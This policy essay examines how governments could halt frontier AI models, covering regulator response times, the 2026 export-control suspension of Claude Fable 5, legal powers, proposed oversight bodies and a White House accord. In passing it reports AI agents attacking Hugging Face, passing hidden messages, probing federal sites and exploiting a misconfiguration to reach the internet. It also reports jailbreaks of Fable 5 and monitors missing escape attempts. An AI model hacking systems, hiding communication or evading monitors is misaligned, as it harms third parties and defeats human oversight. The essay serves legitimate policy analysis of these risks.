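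If models were blocked by default until evaluated, an understaffed agency would block every model, including harmless ones, and a government hostile to AI could ban it by cutting the agency's budget. Khan suggests giving the evaluator a limited extension if it misses the deadline, or enough money to keep pace with releases. An extension seems best for models that have already crossed a dangerous capability threshold, since an unfinished evaluation matters most for them. For other models, automatic permission once the deadline passes is easier to defend.

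Anthropic proposed a stricter system a few days after OpenAI made its proposal. According to Khan, it resembles aviation regulation, and the government could block or reverse the release of a model that failed its tests. The power to reverse a release would make a missed deadline matter less, because the evaluator could finish late and still act on what it found. That power would not help if the model's weights were already public.

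### What companies did with their own triggers

Anthropic's early policy contained the best-known trigger set by any company. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the company had promised to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before reaching the next level. It withdrew the promise on 24 February 2026. The new policy separates what Anthropic will do regardless of its competitors from more demanding measures that it recommends for the whole industry. Anthropic says it cannot commit to those measures unilaterally.

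Anthropic argues that if one careful developer paused while others carried on, the least careful would set the pace and the careful one could no longer do useful safety research. It also says the federal government was slow to act and some of the strongest safeguards may be impossible for a single company. RAND, a research organisation, concluded that nobody can currently protect model weights against the most capable state hackers, and that doing so would probably require help from national security agencies. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* quotes an executive as saying it made no sense to "make unilateral commitments … if competitors are blazing ahead".

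Mowshowitz reports in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many outsiders thought Anthropic had broken its word, and that some concluded safety commitments from any laboratory were worthless. The second conclusion goes too far, because the policy had produced real safeguards. But a promise to pause is useful only when pausing would hurt the company, and Anthropic gave up the promise before that situation arose. It revised the policy three more times by 26 May. A company can rewrite its own triggers, so a regulator cannot rely on them to stay fixed.

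Anthropic kept some conditional commitments. It aims to follow its recommendations for the industry when it can be confident that the other relevant developers are doing the same. A law that bound all of them would largely meet that condition within one country, and a conditional treaty could do so between countries.

OpenAI, by contrast, paused twice in 2026. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026) describes what the company did after its agents attacked Hugging Face in July. OpenAI immediately stopped its frontier models from running in research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools with internet access, then let the work resume case by case under tighter controls. For two weeks, it also stopped reinforcement learning (training in which a model practises tasks and receives rewards) on its latest models intended for release. Its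 largest planned run stayed on hold for longer, and *Path to Astra* (OpenAI, 2026) reports that it restarted on 28 August.

Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks*, reports that these were the company's first pauses over safety. OpenAI's safety policy, the Preparedness Framework, had committed it to pausing development if a model reached the "Critical" level. The company cited both the attack and Astra's hacking skill as reasons for slowing down, so outsiders can't tell whether Astra's skill would have been enough without the embarrassment of the attack. Some training and evaluation of Astra continued. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reports that by 18 August OpenAI was rewriting the framework, most of which dated from 2023.

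The second pause came in late September. KQED's *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites* reports that OpenAI stopped training its latest models hours after disclosing that its agents had behaved unexpectedly on federal websites during the summer. KSL's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training with enhanced security, no internet access* attributes the pause to a different event, in which an internal research model briefly exploited a configuration mistake to get limited internet access. KSL dates that event to 2 September and other reports date it to 20 September, so OpenAI took between five and 23 days to stop training.

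OpenAI had said it would resume once it was confident that it had additional safeguards. It resumed on 1 October, after less than a week, without needing anyone else's agreement. Three weeks later, METR and Redwood Research said they had found several new vulnerabilities in its internal systems. OpenAI's pauses show that a leading developer can stop some of its most valuable work at short notice and survive, but they are much weaker evidence that a developer will stop for long enough.

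### How long a response takes

A regulator's response time is the sum of the days it needs to receive a report, test the model, decide what to do and enforce the decision. The table compares an unprepared regulator with a prepared one.

| Step | Unprepared | Prepared |
|---|---|---|
| Reporting | 15 days | 3 days |
| Testing | 30 days | 5 days |
| Decision | 30 days | 2 days |
| Enforcement | 14 days | 1 day |
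| Total | 89 days | 11 days |
| Growth in capability by then | 97% | 9% |

The reporting times are the general limits in California's and New York's laws. Thirty days is the longest review period in the June executive order, and five days is roughly how long OpenAI took to find that it could not rule out a critical capability in Astra. One day for enforcement is realistic if the company cooperates, since the government gave Anthropic only 90 minutes to obey its export controls. The times for a decision and for enforcement by an unprepared regulator are assumptions.

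The growth figures assume that capability doubles every three months, or 91 days, so it grows by a factor of 2^(*t*/91) in *t* days. An unprepared regulator would therefore be dealing with a developer whose newest system was almost twice as capable as the one in the original report.

The true rate is uncertain, and danger may grow faster or slower than capability. Progress also comes in jumps when companies finish new models. But the problem doesn't depend on the exact rate. AISI estimated in February 2026 that hacking skill was doubling every 4.7 months, and at that pace capability would still grow by 54 percent in 89 days.

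A slow regulator has to set its trigger lower. Suppose a model becomes dangerous at a score of 100. A regulator that needs 89 days must act when a developer's best model scores about 51, while one that needs 11 days can wait until 92. Many models that score between 51 and 92 will never become dangerous, and the slow regulator has to stop them all. Companies that dislike false alarms therefore have good reason to want a fast regulator.

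The calculation starts when the developer realises that it has something to report, which may be much too late. OpenAI staff saw their agents' hidden messages around 26 May, but the company did not connect the agents with the attack on Hugging Face until 20 July, 55 days later. Faster government action could not have shortened that delay. Including it, the prepared regulator would take 66 days, and capability would grow by 65 percent in that time. The unprepared regulator would take 144 days, and capability would triple.

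### The grounding of the Boeing 737 MAX

Even an experienced regulator can be slow when the evidence is disputed. On 29 October 2018 a Boeing 737 MAX crashed off Indonesia, killing 189 people. Nine days later the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) ordered airlines to tell pilots how to deal with a fault that could push the aircraft's nose down. In December an internal FAA analysis, which a congressional committee published a year later, estimated that the fault could cause about 15 more fatal crashes over the fleet's lifetime if nobody fixed it. The 737 MAX kept flying while Boeing worked on new software.

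A second 737 MAX crashed in Ethiopia on 10 March 2019 and killed 157 people. China grounded the aircraft the next day. The FAA said on 12 March that it had no basis for doing the same, then grounded the aircraft on 13 March after new data suggested that the two crashes were similar. By then, 135 days had passed since the first crash, enough time for AI capability to grow by a factor of 2.8 if it doubles every three months.

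The FAA took so long to ground the fleet because it thought that instructions to pilots were enough, and because it wanted evidence of a common cause first. Reporting and enforcement added very little delay, since the FAA knew about the fault within days and airlines obeyed the grounding order at once. If Boeing had needed to prove after the first crash that the aircraft was safe to fly, the FAA's own estimate would have made that very difficult.

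Stopping an AI model is easier in one respect than grounding an aircraft, because it doesn't leave passengers stranded. But the aircraft stayed the same for all 135 days, so what investigators learned about the first crash was still true at the second. An AI regulator that took as long could find that the developer had already replaced the model under investigation.

### What shortens the delay

The quickest improvement is to stop the activity first and investigate afterwards. OpenAI introduced such a rule after the July attack. Its monitoring system is meant to send an alert within 30 minutes of detecting worrying behaviour. If staff can't establish conclusively within another 30 minutes that one of the most serious alerts is a false alarm, they are supposed to pause the training run or evaluation. The monitoring uses about 20 percent as much compute as the activity it covers.

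A regulator could make this rule compulsory and require the company to report every pause longer than, say, a day. Officials could then take 11 days to decide with the dangerous activity already paused. The rule would do nothing about behaviour that the monitor missed, and AISI's escape tests suggest it could miss a lot. The rule would also need an outside check, because staff under pressure to finish a run might be too quick to declare a false alarm.

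Officials can save more time by drafting orders in advance. A draft could leave the model's name blank but state which activities must stop, which may continue, and what evidence would end the halt. It could divide activities as OpenAI did in its first pause, when it kept its largest training run on hold, allowed smaller runs that helped test the safeguards, and moved safety research to the new secure systems first. An order that banned all work on a model would also stop the research needed to make it safe. For risks that could be widespread and hard to reverse, Qiao and colleagues recommend keeping several options ready, including human takeover, reduced functions, a return to an earlier version, and complete shutdown.

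Exercises show whether such plans work. American nuclear power plants have to rehearse a major emergency with state and local authorities every two years, but AI has no equivalent routine. Qiao and colleagues found particularly clear gaps in cross-border exercises and in learning from past incidents.

The incidents of 2026 would make good scenarios. In one exercise, officials could receive only Hugging Face's first report, which named no attacker, and see how long they took to identify the developer. In another, they could order a company to cut off foreign users. When the government did this in June, Anthropic could not separate foreign users from everyone else, so the whole world lost access to the model. It is much better to discover such a problem in a rehearsal. Companies should take part too, because officials cannot test a shutdown procedure that only the developer can operate.

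Experts on call would mostly speed up the testing. Khan thinks a shortage of specialists will limit CAISI more than a shortage of compute, and that the government still lacks usable arrangements for sharing classified information with its evaluators. A regulator could keep a list of outside specialists in hacking, biology and AI training who already have security clearances and have been checked for conflicts of interest. Those checks can take months, so a government that began them after the first alarming report would use up its whole response time before the specialists saw the evidence.

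## The legal power to stop a model and to let it resume

Officials need a law that lets them stop a model. In June 2026 the United States had no law written for that purpose, so the government used export controls, which restrict what companies may send abroad. Two of the world's most capable models went offline for 18 days.

### The June 2026 shutdown

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which shared an underlying model, on 9 June. Fable 5 was for the general public and had strong safeguards against use in cyberattacks. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and only a small number of trusted organisations could use it for defensive security work.

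On the day of the release, Xander Davies of AISI announced "substantial progress" towards a universal jailbreak, a technique that would get past Fable 5's safeguards for a wide range of harmful tasks. According to SiliconANGLE (2026), his team needed a few hours to make the model answer malicious questions and two more days to make it sometimes carry out several steps of an attack. Researchers at Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, also got past the safeguards. They had Fable 5 identify software vulnerabilities and write code showing how to exploit one of them.

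Rasser (2026), in *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down*, describes a 24-hour scramble in which Amazon's chief executive took the findings to the Treasury secretary. At 5:21 pm on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. The letter required the company, "until further notice", to have a licence before giving any foreign national access to either model, anywhere in the world, under threat of criminal and civil penalties. News Times (2026), which carried Bloomberg's report, adds that Lutnick did not explain why the restrictions were necessary. They applied even to Anthropic's foreign employees. The company had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it withdrew both models from everyone.

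The government's account comes mainly from David Sacks, the former White House AI czar, as reported in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026). Sacks said a trusted partner had demonstrated a jailbreak serious enough to make a cyber weapon work. He said the administration asked Anthropic to fix the problem or withdraw the model, Anthropic refused, and the government reluctantly turned to export controls.

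Anthropic gave a different account in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). The company said that officials had given it only verbal evidence of a narrow jailbreak, which amounted to asking the model to read some code and fix the flaws. It argued that if everyone had to recall models over such findings, this would "essentially halt all new model deployments". Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports later tests in which every model the company tried, including the much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5, could produce the same exploit code.

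Anthropic's claim about weaker models is specific and, if true, would damage the government's case. But the company had an interest in playing down the danger, and AISI's results sound more serious than the Amazon finding as Anthropic described it. Neither side's account makes clear whether Anthropic had a fair chance to fix the fault first. Four members of Congress, two from each party, asked Lutnick about this on 18 June in *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (Office of Rep. Liccardo, 2026). They also asked what evidence the department had, whether it had tested other models by the same standard, and who would decide when access could return.

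Lutnick lifted the controls in stages. On 26 June he let a list of approved organisations use Mythos 5 without a licence. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) quotes him as saying that Anthropic had committed to work with the government on "protocols and standards and releases", but gives no further detail. He lifted the remaining controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 was available to the public again the next day.

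By then Anthropic had trained a new filter that blocked Amazon's technique in over 99 percent of cases, though it also blocked harmless coding requests more often. The company promised to give the government early access to important new models and their safeguards, report serious jailbreaks quickly, provide staff and compute for joint research, and help develop a voluntary industry standard. Lutnick wrote on X that the two weeks of work had ensured Fable's "alignment" with American interests, according to Bove (2026).

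### Whether the order was lawful

Lutnick used an "is informed" letter, which lets the Commerce Department tell a company privately, and without public consultation, that it now needs an export licence. The department has often sent such letters to companies that sell chips and chipmaking equipment to China, but Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* calls the breadth of this one unprecedented.

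Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* examines the two provisions Lutnick cited. One covers exports that could help the military intelligence services of certain countries, including Russia, China and Venezuela. But the order applied to citizens of every foreign country, and Lutnick did not say which military uses worried him. The other provision allows interim controls on emerging technology essential to national security. The members of Congress asked whether the department had followed the consultation process this provision requires.

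A more basic doubt is whether using a model over the internet counts as an export. Giving controlled technology or source code to a foreign national inside the United States legally counts as an export to that person's home country. But someone who uses Fable 5 receives only its answers, not its weights or source code. The Commerce Department said in 2016 that potential access to a technology is not a release of it, and it has treated cloud computing as a service outside the rules. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed a bill to extend export controls to remote access, which suggests that many legislators thought existing law did not cover it.

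The government could reply that some of a model's answers are controlled technology. Rozenshtein suggests they could be, if they contained information needed to build cyber weapons. That might justify controlling those answers, but it would justify banning all foreign access only if Anthropic's filters could not block them. The government could also argue that foreign companies can copy a model's abilities by training their own models on its answers. According to Harvard Law Review, this argument is weak because the rules already exclude compiled software from this kind of control, even though a skilled engineer can partly reconstruct its source code.

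No court ruled on whether the order was lawful. Legion LegalTech, which had built its platform on Fable 5, sued on 23 June and asked a federal judge in Washington to cancel the order. It argued that the order exceeded both the export-control law and the law on emergency economic powers, according to MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US to undo Fable 5, Mythos 5* (2026). Legion dropped the case after access returned. In Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360*, one of its lawyers complained that an agency could shut off commercial AI "without warning, without evidence, and without process". The government could issue a similar order, and a short shutdown might again end before a judge could rule.

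### A halt without a procedure

The order was fast enough for a backstop. In *Two Export-Control Readings of the Fable 5 Suspension*, Loveless, an export lawyer, presents the case that if a jailbreak might give foreigners dangerous hacking abilities, the cautious course is to stop access first and settle the technical merits later. That is sensible when the report of a jailbreak is credible and the possible harm is grave. But no rule required the government to settle the merits in front of anyone independent. It negotiated with Anthropic instead, and outsiders still cannot tell whose account was right.

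The order also fit the danger poorly. It let American criminals keep using Fable 5, and they lost access only because Anthropic could not tell Americans from foreigners. A company with better identity checks would have kept serving those criminals while cutting off security teams in allied countries. Rozenshtein warns that export controls might also keep foreign researchers at the company away from the model they were supposed to repair.

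Lutnick had set no condition for lifting the order, which gave the government a great deal of leverage in the negotiation. Most of what Anthropic promised seems useful for safety, but much of it had little to do with Amazon's jailbreak. Another official could use the same leverage to demand something that made people less safe, or that only helped the government politically.

### Existing and proposed powers

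Most powers to stop a model apply to its release or to foreigners' access, but not to its training or internal use. They would not have prevented the July attack on Hugging Face, which came mostly from unreleased models. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* is unusual in proposing ways to stop or slow the research itself. The table compares its simplest proposal with other powers.

| Power | What it can stop | Who decides | Appeal | What ends the halt |
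|---|---|---|---|---|
| US export controls | Foreign nationals' access, perhaps including staff | Commerce Department | To the department; narrow court review | The department lifts the licence requirement |
| US emergency economic powers | Dealings in which foreigners have an interest | President | Courts | The president, or Congress over a likely veto |
| Defense Production Act | Perhaps training, by redirecting compute | President | Courts | The president withdraws the order |
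| EU AI Act | Availability of a released model in the EU | European Commission | EU courts | The Commission, which can accept binding commitments |
| Hawley-Blumenthal bill | Release by a developer that avoids testing | Energy Department | Courts | The developer complies with the testing programme |
| Licensing | Whatever the law says needs a licence | Licensing agency | Usually a hearing, then courts | The agency grants or restores the licence |
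| AI Futures Project's pause | Training and other work on capabilities | Federal government, with auditors | None set out | The government replaces it with longer-term limits |

The three existing American powers all have serious gaps. Export-control decisions are exempt from most of the law that normally lets courts review agency decisions, so a challenger generally has to show that an order violated the Constitution or went beyond the statute. Emergency economic powers may cover online services more easily than export controls do, and sanctions on Russia already apply to some cloud services. But those powers exempt "informational materials", and in 2020 federal judges relied on that exemption to block President Trump's first attempt to ban TikTok.

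The Defense Production Act is better suited to making a company produce something than to making it stop. Under the Act, a president can require companies to fill government orders first and can direct scarce resources, which might include compute. Using it to order a halt would be legally doubtful, and courts can block a president who goes beyond what Congress has authorised. In 1952, during the Korean War, the Supreme Court ruled against President Truman's seizure of the country's steel mills because Congress had not authorised it.

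The EU has the clearest existing power to stop a model. Under the AI Act, the Commission can demand that a developer reduce a serious risk, restrict a model's availability, or withdraw or recall it. The developer normally has at least ten working days to respond before the Commission acts, though the Commission can act sooner in an emergency. A company that disobeys can be fined 3 percent of its worldwide yearly revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. If the developer offers suitable safeguards, the Commission can make them binding and close the case. However, the Act mostly leaves out research models that no customer can use.

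In September 2025 Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, introduced the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act. It would require developers of the largest models to take part in a testing programme at the Department of Energy before releasing them, with fines of at least $1 million a day for violations. The bill does not make passing the tests a condition of release. If a test showed that a model was dangerous, officials would still need another power to stop it. For the longer term, the bill relies on a plan that the department would send to Congress.

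Licensing closes that gap by requiring developers to get permission first. Anderljung and colleagues raised the option of a licence for development, which would also cover models that are never released. Licensing law can also include a fast emergency stop. American drug law, for example, lets the health secretary suspend a drug's approval immediately if the drug poses an imminent hazard, but the secretary must offer the maker an expedited hearing. The main drawback of licensing is delay, as with any rule that blocks models by default.

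Rasser proposes a statute that would create an AI security review agency and give it new legal authority to order emergency remedies. The agency would apply the same process to every developer and choose remedies in proportion to the evidence. For a jailbreak like Amazon's, a proportionate remedy might have been to block some types of request while investigators checked the report. That would have left Fable 5 available for other work, and the agency could have ordered a broader halt if investigators had found a wider danger.

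### Slowing the research itself

The AI Futures Project describes four ways the United States could slow development:

- A temporary pause. Companies would have to use all their compute to serve customers, which would leave none for training. Customers could keep using existing models, and the companies would still earn money.
- Limits on how companies use compute. For example, 70 percent might have to go to customers and 25 percent to safety research, leaving 5 percent for improving capabilities.
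- A delay on using new models for AI research. Companies could automate this research only with models that had finished training at least, say, nine months earlier.
- A ceiling on risk. Independent assessors would estimate the danger from each company's work, and the government would set a monthly maximum.

Under the second option, companies could label ordinary research as safety research. To address this, the group would require them to publish the results and most of the code. A company that used its safety compute to improve capabilities would then pay for the work and share the benefits with its competitors. But if companies must publish too much, they may keep their most advanced methods out of safety experiments, which would make the experiments less useful. The group therefore suggests starting with about 5 percent and raising the share if the rule works.

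The fourth option best fits the purpose of a backstop, because it lets development speed up when it is safe and slows it when it isn't. It is also the hardest to carry out. In the group's example, each company may run a 1 percent risk of irreversible AI takeover per month. If three companies ran that risk for 18 months, the total risk would be about 42 percent (1 − 0.99⁵⁴). If the true monthly risk were twice what assessors estimated, the total would be about 66 percent. The group suggests such a high monthly limit because full-speed development carries a 75 percent risk in its example, and because it assumes that a stricter American limit could let China take the lead.

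The group thinks the government could impose the proposed pause with almost no technical preparation. Auditors inside each company would check how it used its compute, although companies could still stockpile training data and improve their methods during the pause. But no existing American power clearly allows the government to order a company to stop training, so Congress would probably have to pass a law. The group wants an aggressive slowdown to begin by the time AI can fully automate coding. When its members wrote the proposal, they expected this to happen between 2027 and 2030, so a bill that took two years to pass could be too late.

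### Conditions for resuming

If nobody has decided what should end a halt, it may last too long or end too soon. Officials may keep it in place to win concessions, or because they don't want the blame if something goes wrong after they lift it. They may also give in to commercial pressure before the danger has passed. Rozenshtein noted that in June the government had its own reason to settle quickly, because a long ban could have shaken confidence in the American AI industry.

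The FAA kept the Boeing 737 MAX grounded for 20 months, then allowed flights to resume in November 2020 subject to new flight-control software, wiring changes, pilot training and a test flight for each stored aircraft. Because these conditions were clear, airlines knew what they had to do, and regulators abroad could examine the same changes before making their own decisions.

An AI regulator often won't be able to write such a list, because it may be dealing with a fault that nobody knows how to fix. It can still say what evidence it would accept and who will check that evidence. For example, it could require that outside reviewers accept a safety case and that government evaluators test the repaired model. Anthropic says that CAISI tested its safeguards in June and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". A published verdict from CAISI itself would have been more convincing.

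The condition for resuming should cover the model's total risk, because fixing one reported fault may not be enough. Suppose officials think there is a 10 percent chance that a model is dangerous, half of it from one jailbreak and half from other weaknesses. If the developer removes 99 percent of the risk from the jailbreak, the chance of danger falls only to about 5 percent. That is still above the 2 percent limit in the earlier example, so officials should keep the model offline, but a condition that covered only the jailbreak would allow it to resume.

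Restoring access in stages can reduce the number of people who could misuse a model if its repair fails. Lutnick, for example, let selected organisations use Mythos 5 four days before he lifted the other controls. A regulator would have to choose the first users by published criteria, however, because early access to a leading model is valuable and an official could hand it out as a favour. It could also restart training in stages, as OpenAI did after the July attack.

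A law could also put a short time limit on emergency orders, as American courts already do. A judge can issue a temporary restraining order without hearing the other side, but it normally expires within 14 days. Under a similar rule, Lutnick could have stopped both models on 12 June, but by 26 June he would have had to present his evidence to a court or lift the order. If the court found a serious danger, the halt could continue until the developer met the conditions for ending it. Letting the order expire automatically would be dangerous if safety research needed months to find an answer.

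### How governments could misuse the power

A government can use a power meant to make AI safer to punish a company it dislikes, or to make the company remove its safeguards. The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic strongly supports this objection.

Anthropic's contracts barred the military from using Claude for lethal autonomous warfare or mass surveillance of Americans. On 24 February 2026 Pete Hegseth, who heads the Pentagon, gave the company three days to accept "all lawful uses". If it refused, he would label it a supply chain risk, and so a danger to national security, or he might invoke the Defense Production Act to compel it, as an essential supplier, to provide Claude without the restrictions.

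Anthropic refused. On 27 February President Trump told every federal agency to stop using its products, and Hegseth announced that companies doing business with the military could not have any commercial dealings with Anthropic. Anthropic estimated that the measures would cost it billions of dollars in 2026.

Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California suspended the measures within about a month and ruled against the government on 27 August. Her *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) found that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its public criticism and had denied it notice and a chance to respond. The Pentagon's whole justification was a four-page memorandum written after the first two measures. A central concern was that Anthropic might disable or alter Claude during a military operation, but the evidence showed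 that the company could not do so. The day after Hegseth formally declared Anthropic a risk, the official who wrote the memorandum told the company that the two sides were "very close" to agreeing a contract.

Another court, however, upheld a separate order. ABC News' *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026) reports that on 25 September the federal appeals court in Washington upheld the Pentagon's exclusion of Claude under a 2018 procurement law. The majority found "ample support" for the decision, and one judge dissented. CCIA, a technology trade association, objects in *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) that the ruling widens what counts as a supply chain risk and leaves contractors less certain where they stand. Courts can therefore check some abuses, but a broadly worded security law may leave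 them few limits to enforce.

These two purchasing rules could not take Claude away from the general public. Lutnick's June order, a single letter, did that. Hegseth celebrated the order, and some observers suspected that the government was retaliating again. The Amazon report gave officials a separate reason to act, so the suspicion remains unproved. A fair procedure would have made the suspicion easier to confirm or dismiss, because officials would have had to show their evidence and explain why they left similar models alone.

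The dispute also shows how a power to halt models could work against safety. Anthropic had told the Pentagon that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous weapons. If Hegseth had been able to stop all of the company's models until it dropped its restriction on that use, Anthropic would have found it much harder to refuse.

### Whether to write the power into law

Winter and Bullock do not ask for wider emergency powers because governments might abuse them, and the events of 2026 support that concern. A government that had retaliated against a company for its public criticism would be risky to trust with an easier way to shut companies down.

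Rasser replies that the danger already exists. He argues that without a trusted institution, officials act on one company's unchecked claims about another, which is itself a form of capture. Despite its experience, Anthropic also wants the government to have the power to block unsafe models, but through a process that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". Both have a point, because Congress declined to pass a law for shutdowns and officials used an old law with fewer safeguards to impose one anyway.

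In the earlier calculation of a backstop's value, leaving out emergency powers was the better choice when testing was weak and the risk of misuse was high. That result assumed that leaving them out removed 90 percent of the expected harm from misuse. But leaving them out also gave up about 1.2 units of protection, and the expected harm from misuse was 2 units, so it is worthwhile only if it removes more than about 61 percent of that harm. It may remove much less if officials can improvise with export controls and procurement rules, and a carefully limited statutory power would then be better.

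This works only if the new law makes its procedure the sole way to halt a model over its safety, with the same time limits and court review whichever department asks for the halt. If Congress created an agency with fair procedures but left the improvised powers in place, an impatient administration could ignore the agency and have the Commerce Department send another letter.

Congress could also make it harder to single out a company. The AI Futures Project points out that limits on compute apply to every frontier developer, whereas risk assessments depend on judgement, and bias in them is hard to prove. Congress could therefore let officials order a brief pause for all frontier developers on their own authority, but require a judge's approval to stop just one. In a case like June's, where the reported fault was in one company's product, it would usually be better to stop only that company,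 and a judge could hear an urgent application within hours.

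## Who runs the regulator, who pays for it and who works there

An agency that can halt a model needs staff who can tell when a halt is justified, and enough independence that neither companies nor politicians can steer it. A government could set up such an agency by statute, supervise a body that the industry pays for, or license private verifiers. It could also leave the job to the companies, as the United States largely did in September 2026.

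| Design | Who appoints its leaders | Who pays | Access to models | Who can overrule whom |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Statutory agency | Elected politicians | Taxpayers, or companies through fees set by law | Guaranteed, if the statute says so | Courts and legislators can overrule the agency; it can overrule companies as far as the statute allows |
| Industry-funded body | Member companies and public representatives, under rules that a government agency approves | The companies it oversees | A condition of membership | The government agency can overrule the body, which can overrule companies |
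| Licensed private verifiers | Their owners | The companies that hire them | Set by contract and by the terms of the licence | The government can withdraw a verifier's licence; the verifier can refuse a company its certificate |
| Companies' own controls | The company | The company | Full for its own staff, negotiated for outsiders | The board can overrule managers; no outsider can |

Real institutions often fall between these designs. AISI and CAISI are publicly funded, but neither can make a company hand over a model or follow its advice. Baird (2026) points out in *A Congressional Commission on AI Risk is Overdue* that CAISI's parent, the National Institute of Standards and Technology, builds consensus standards and is not a regulator. The European AI Office has more power, because the AI Act lets the Commission demand access to a model and fine a company that refuses. But the office is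 a department of the Commission, whose political leaders can overrule its staff and must also consider trade with the United States.

OpenAI's June blueprint proposes that Congress make CAISI permanent, with a director who reports to the commerce secretary or another senior cabinet-level official. CAISI would certify private assessors, who would periodically examine the most advanced developers, including the powerful models they use internally and their progress in using AI to speed up AI research. Officials would then see some of the work that pre-release tests miss. But a director who reports to a cabinet member has little independence. Lutnick, who was commerce secretary in June, imposed the export controls on Anthropic and then decided when to lift them.

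### The attempt to copy FINRA

The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA) is a private body that oversees American brokerage firms. Firms that deal with the public generally have to join it, pay its fees and obey its rules, and it can inspect, fine or expel them. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), a federal agency, approves FINRA's rules and can overturn FINRA's penalties.

Demis Hassabis, who heads Google DeepMind, proposed an AI version in *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age* on 14 July 2026, so the plan came from one of the companies that the new body would oversee. The body's board would include independent technical experts and representatives of open-source developers. Industry would probably provide most of the money, because the body would need to pay for first-rate staff and a lot of compute.

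At first, developers would voluntarily share their models for testing up to 30 days before release. Once the tests had proved reliable, a model would have to pass them before anyone could deploy it in the United States. The body would define frontier models by their scores on benchmarks it updated regularly, and the rules could cover foreign and open models too. It would first design its tests with the companies, then learn to build its own and keep them secret so that developers could not train for them.

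Hassabis also suggested that the body could coordinate a slowdown among the leading developers "if deemed necessary". For a backstop, this is the most important part of the plan, but he did not explain who would decide that a slowdown was necessary or what would happen to a company that refused. The mandatory test would apply only to deployment, so it would not have covered the unreleased models that did most of the damage at Hugging Face.

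Some industry leaders supported the plan. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reported that Amodei, Hassabis and Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, broadly agreed on outside testing before release and on a body that could limit access to systems it judged too dangerous. Hassabis hoped the body would be working before the end of the year, according to Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026).

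The administration already had a similar plan. Claims Journal's *US Considers Creating Finra-Like Watchdog to Vet Top AI Models* (2026), a Bloomberg report, describes a proposal for an independent regulator that would report to the SEC. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had helped develop it, and Susie Wiles, the White House chief of staff, was reviewing it. The plan was meant to satisfy banks worried about AI-assisted hacking and AI companies that had complained about the improvised interventions in June. Both industries would have helped set the standards. But nobody had settled which tests the regulator would run, who would fund it or what the SEC would do. The SEC can supervise FINRA because it knows the securities business, but it would have had to learn how to judge a test for biological weapons.

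Officials had circulated a draft executive order to create a self-regulatory organisation for the leading AI companies, but The Information's *Trump Administration Executive Order for New AI Regulator Stalls* reported that it had stalled by August. In September Gadinis (2026), in *Trump just explained why an AI agency cannot work. He is right*, argued for independent standards and audits rather than a regulator controlled by the White House.

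An executive order would in any case have been a weak foundation. FINRA's power over brokers rests on an act of Congress, but courts have still limited what it may do alone. In November 2024 a federal appeals court barred FINRA from expelling a brokerage firm before the SEC had reviewed the decision. The court found that FINRA, a private body, was probably exercising government power without enough supervision. A FINRA for AI could probably test models and recommend a halt, but a public official would have to be ready to confirm it within hours.

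### The White House accord

On 29 September President Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which uses his preferred name for AI. Leaders of six companies signed it with him: OpenAI, Anthropic, Nvidia, Google, xAI and Meta. Microsoft and Amazon were not among the signatories. According to Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, companies that train and deploy frontier models should set up four layers of control:

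- Internal controls that monitor a model's capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, and keep it from hacking into systems.
- An internal team that checks whether these controls work and whether the company fixes the problems they reveal.
- An independent outside auditor or evaluator that makes its own assessment of the controls.
- An independent committee of the company's board that receives reports from everyone else and makes sure the company acts on them.

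The accord has no penalties and creates no new legal duties, though it says that laws might eventually make sense. Trump called it "morally binding". He said of the companies, "They're going to be policing each other" (Scribner, Mills and Curi, 2026, *Trump, top AI leaders agree to voluntary "accord" on AI standards*). In practice, each company mostly polices itself, because it chooses and pays the auditor, who reports to the company's own directors. Amodei called the accord only "a start", while Sacks presented it as the companies accepting responsibility (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*).

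The board committee would matter most when managers ignored a warning. According to Basu, the New York Times reported on the day of the signing that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. A committee that heard directly from the internal team might have taken those warnings more seriously. But its members would still be directors of a company that loses money when it stops work, and no one outside the company could overrule them.

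Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, points out that the accord also doesn't define who is qualified to audit a frontier developer, what makes an auditor independent or how to handle conflicts of interest. An auditor could assess controls it helped design, or accept a scope that leaves out the greatest risks. Desai's firm sells AI audits and would benefit from stricter standards, but OpenAI's limits on what METR and Redwood Research could investigate after the July attack show that the concern is realistic.

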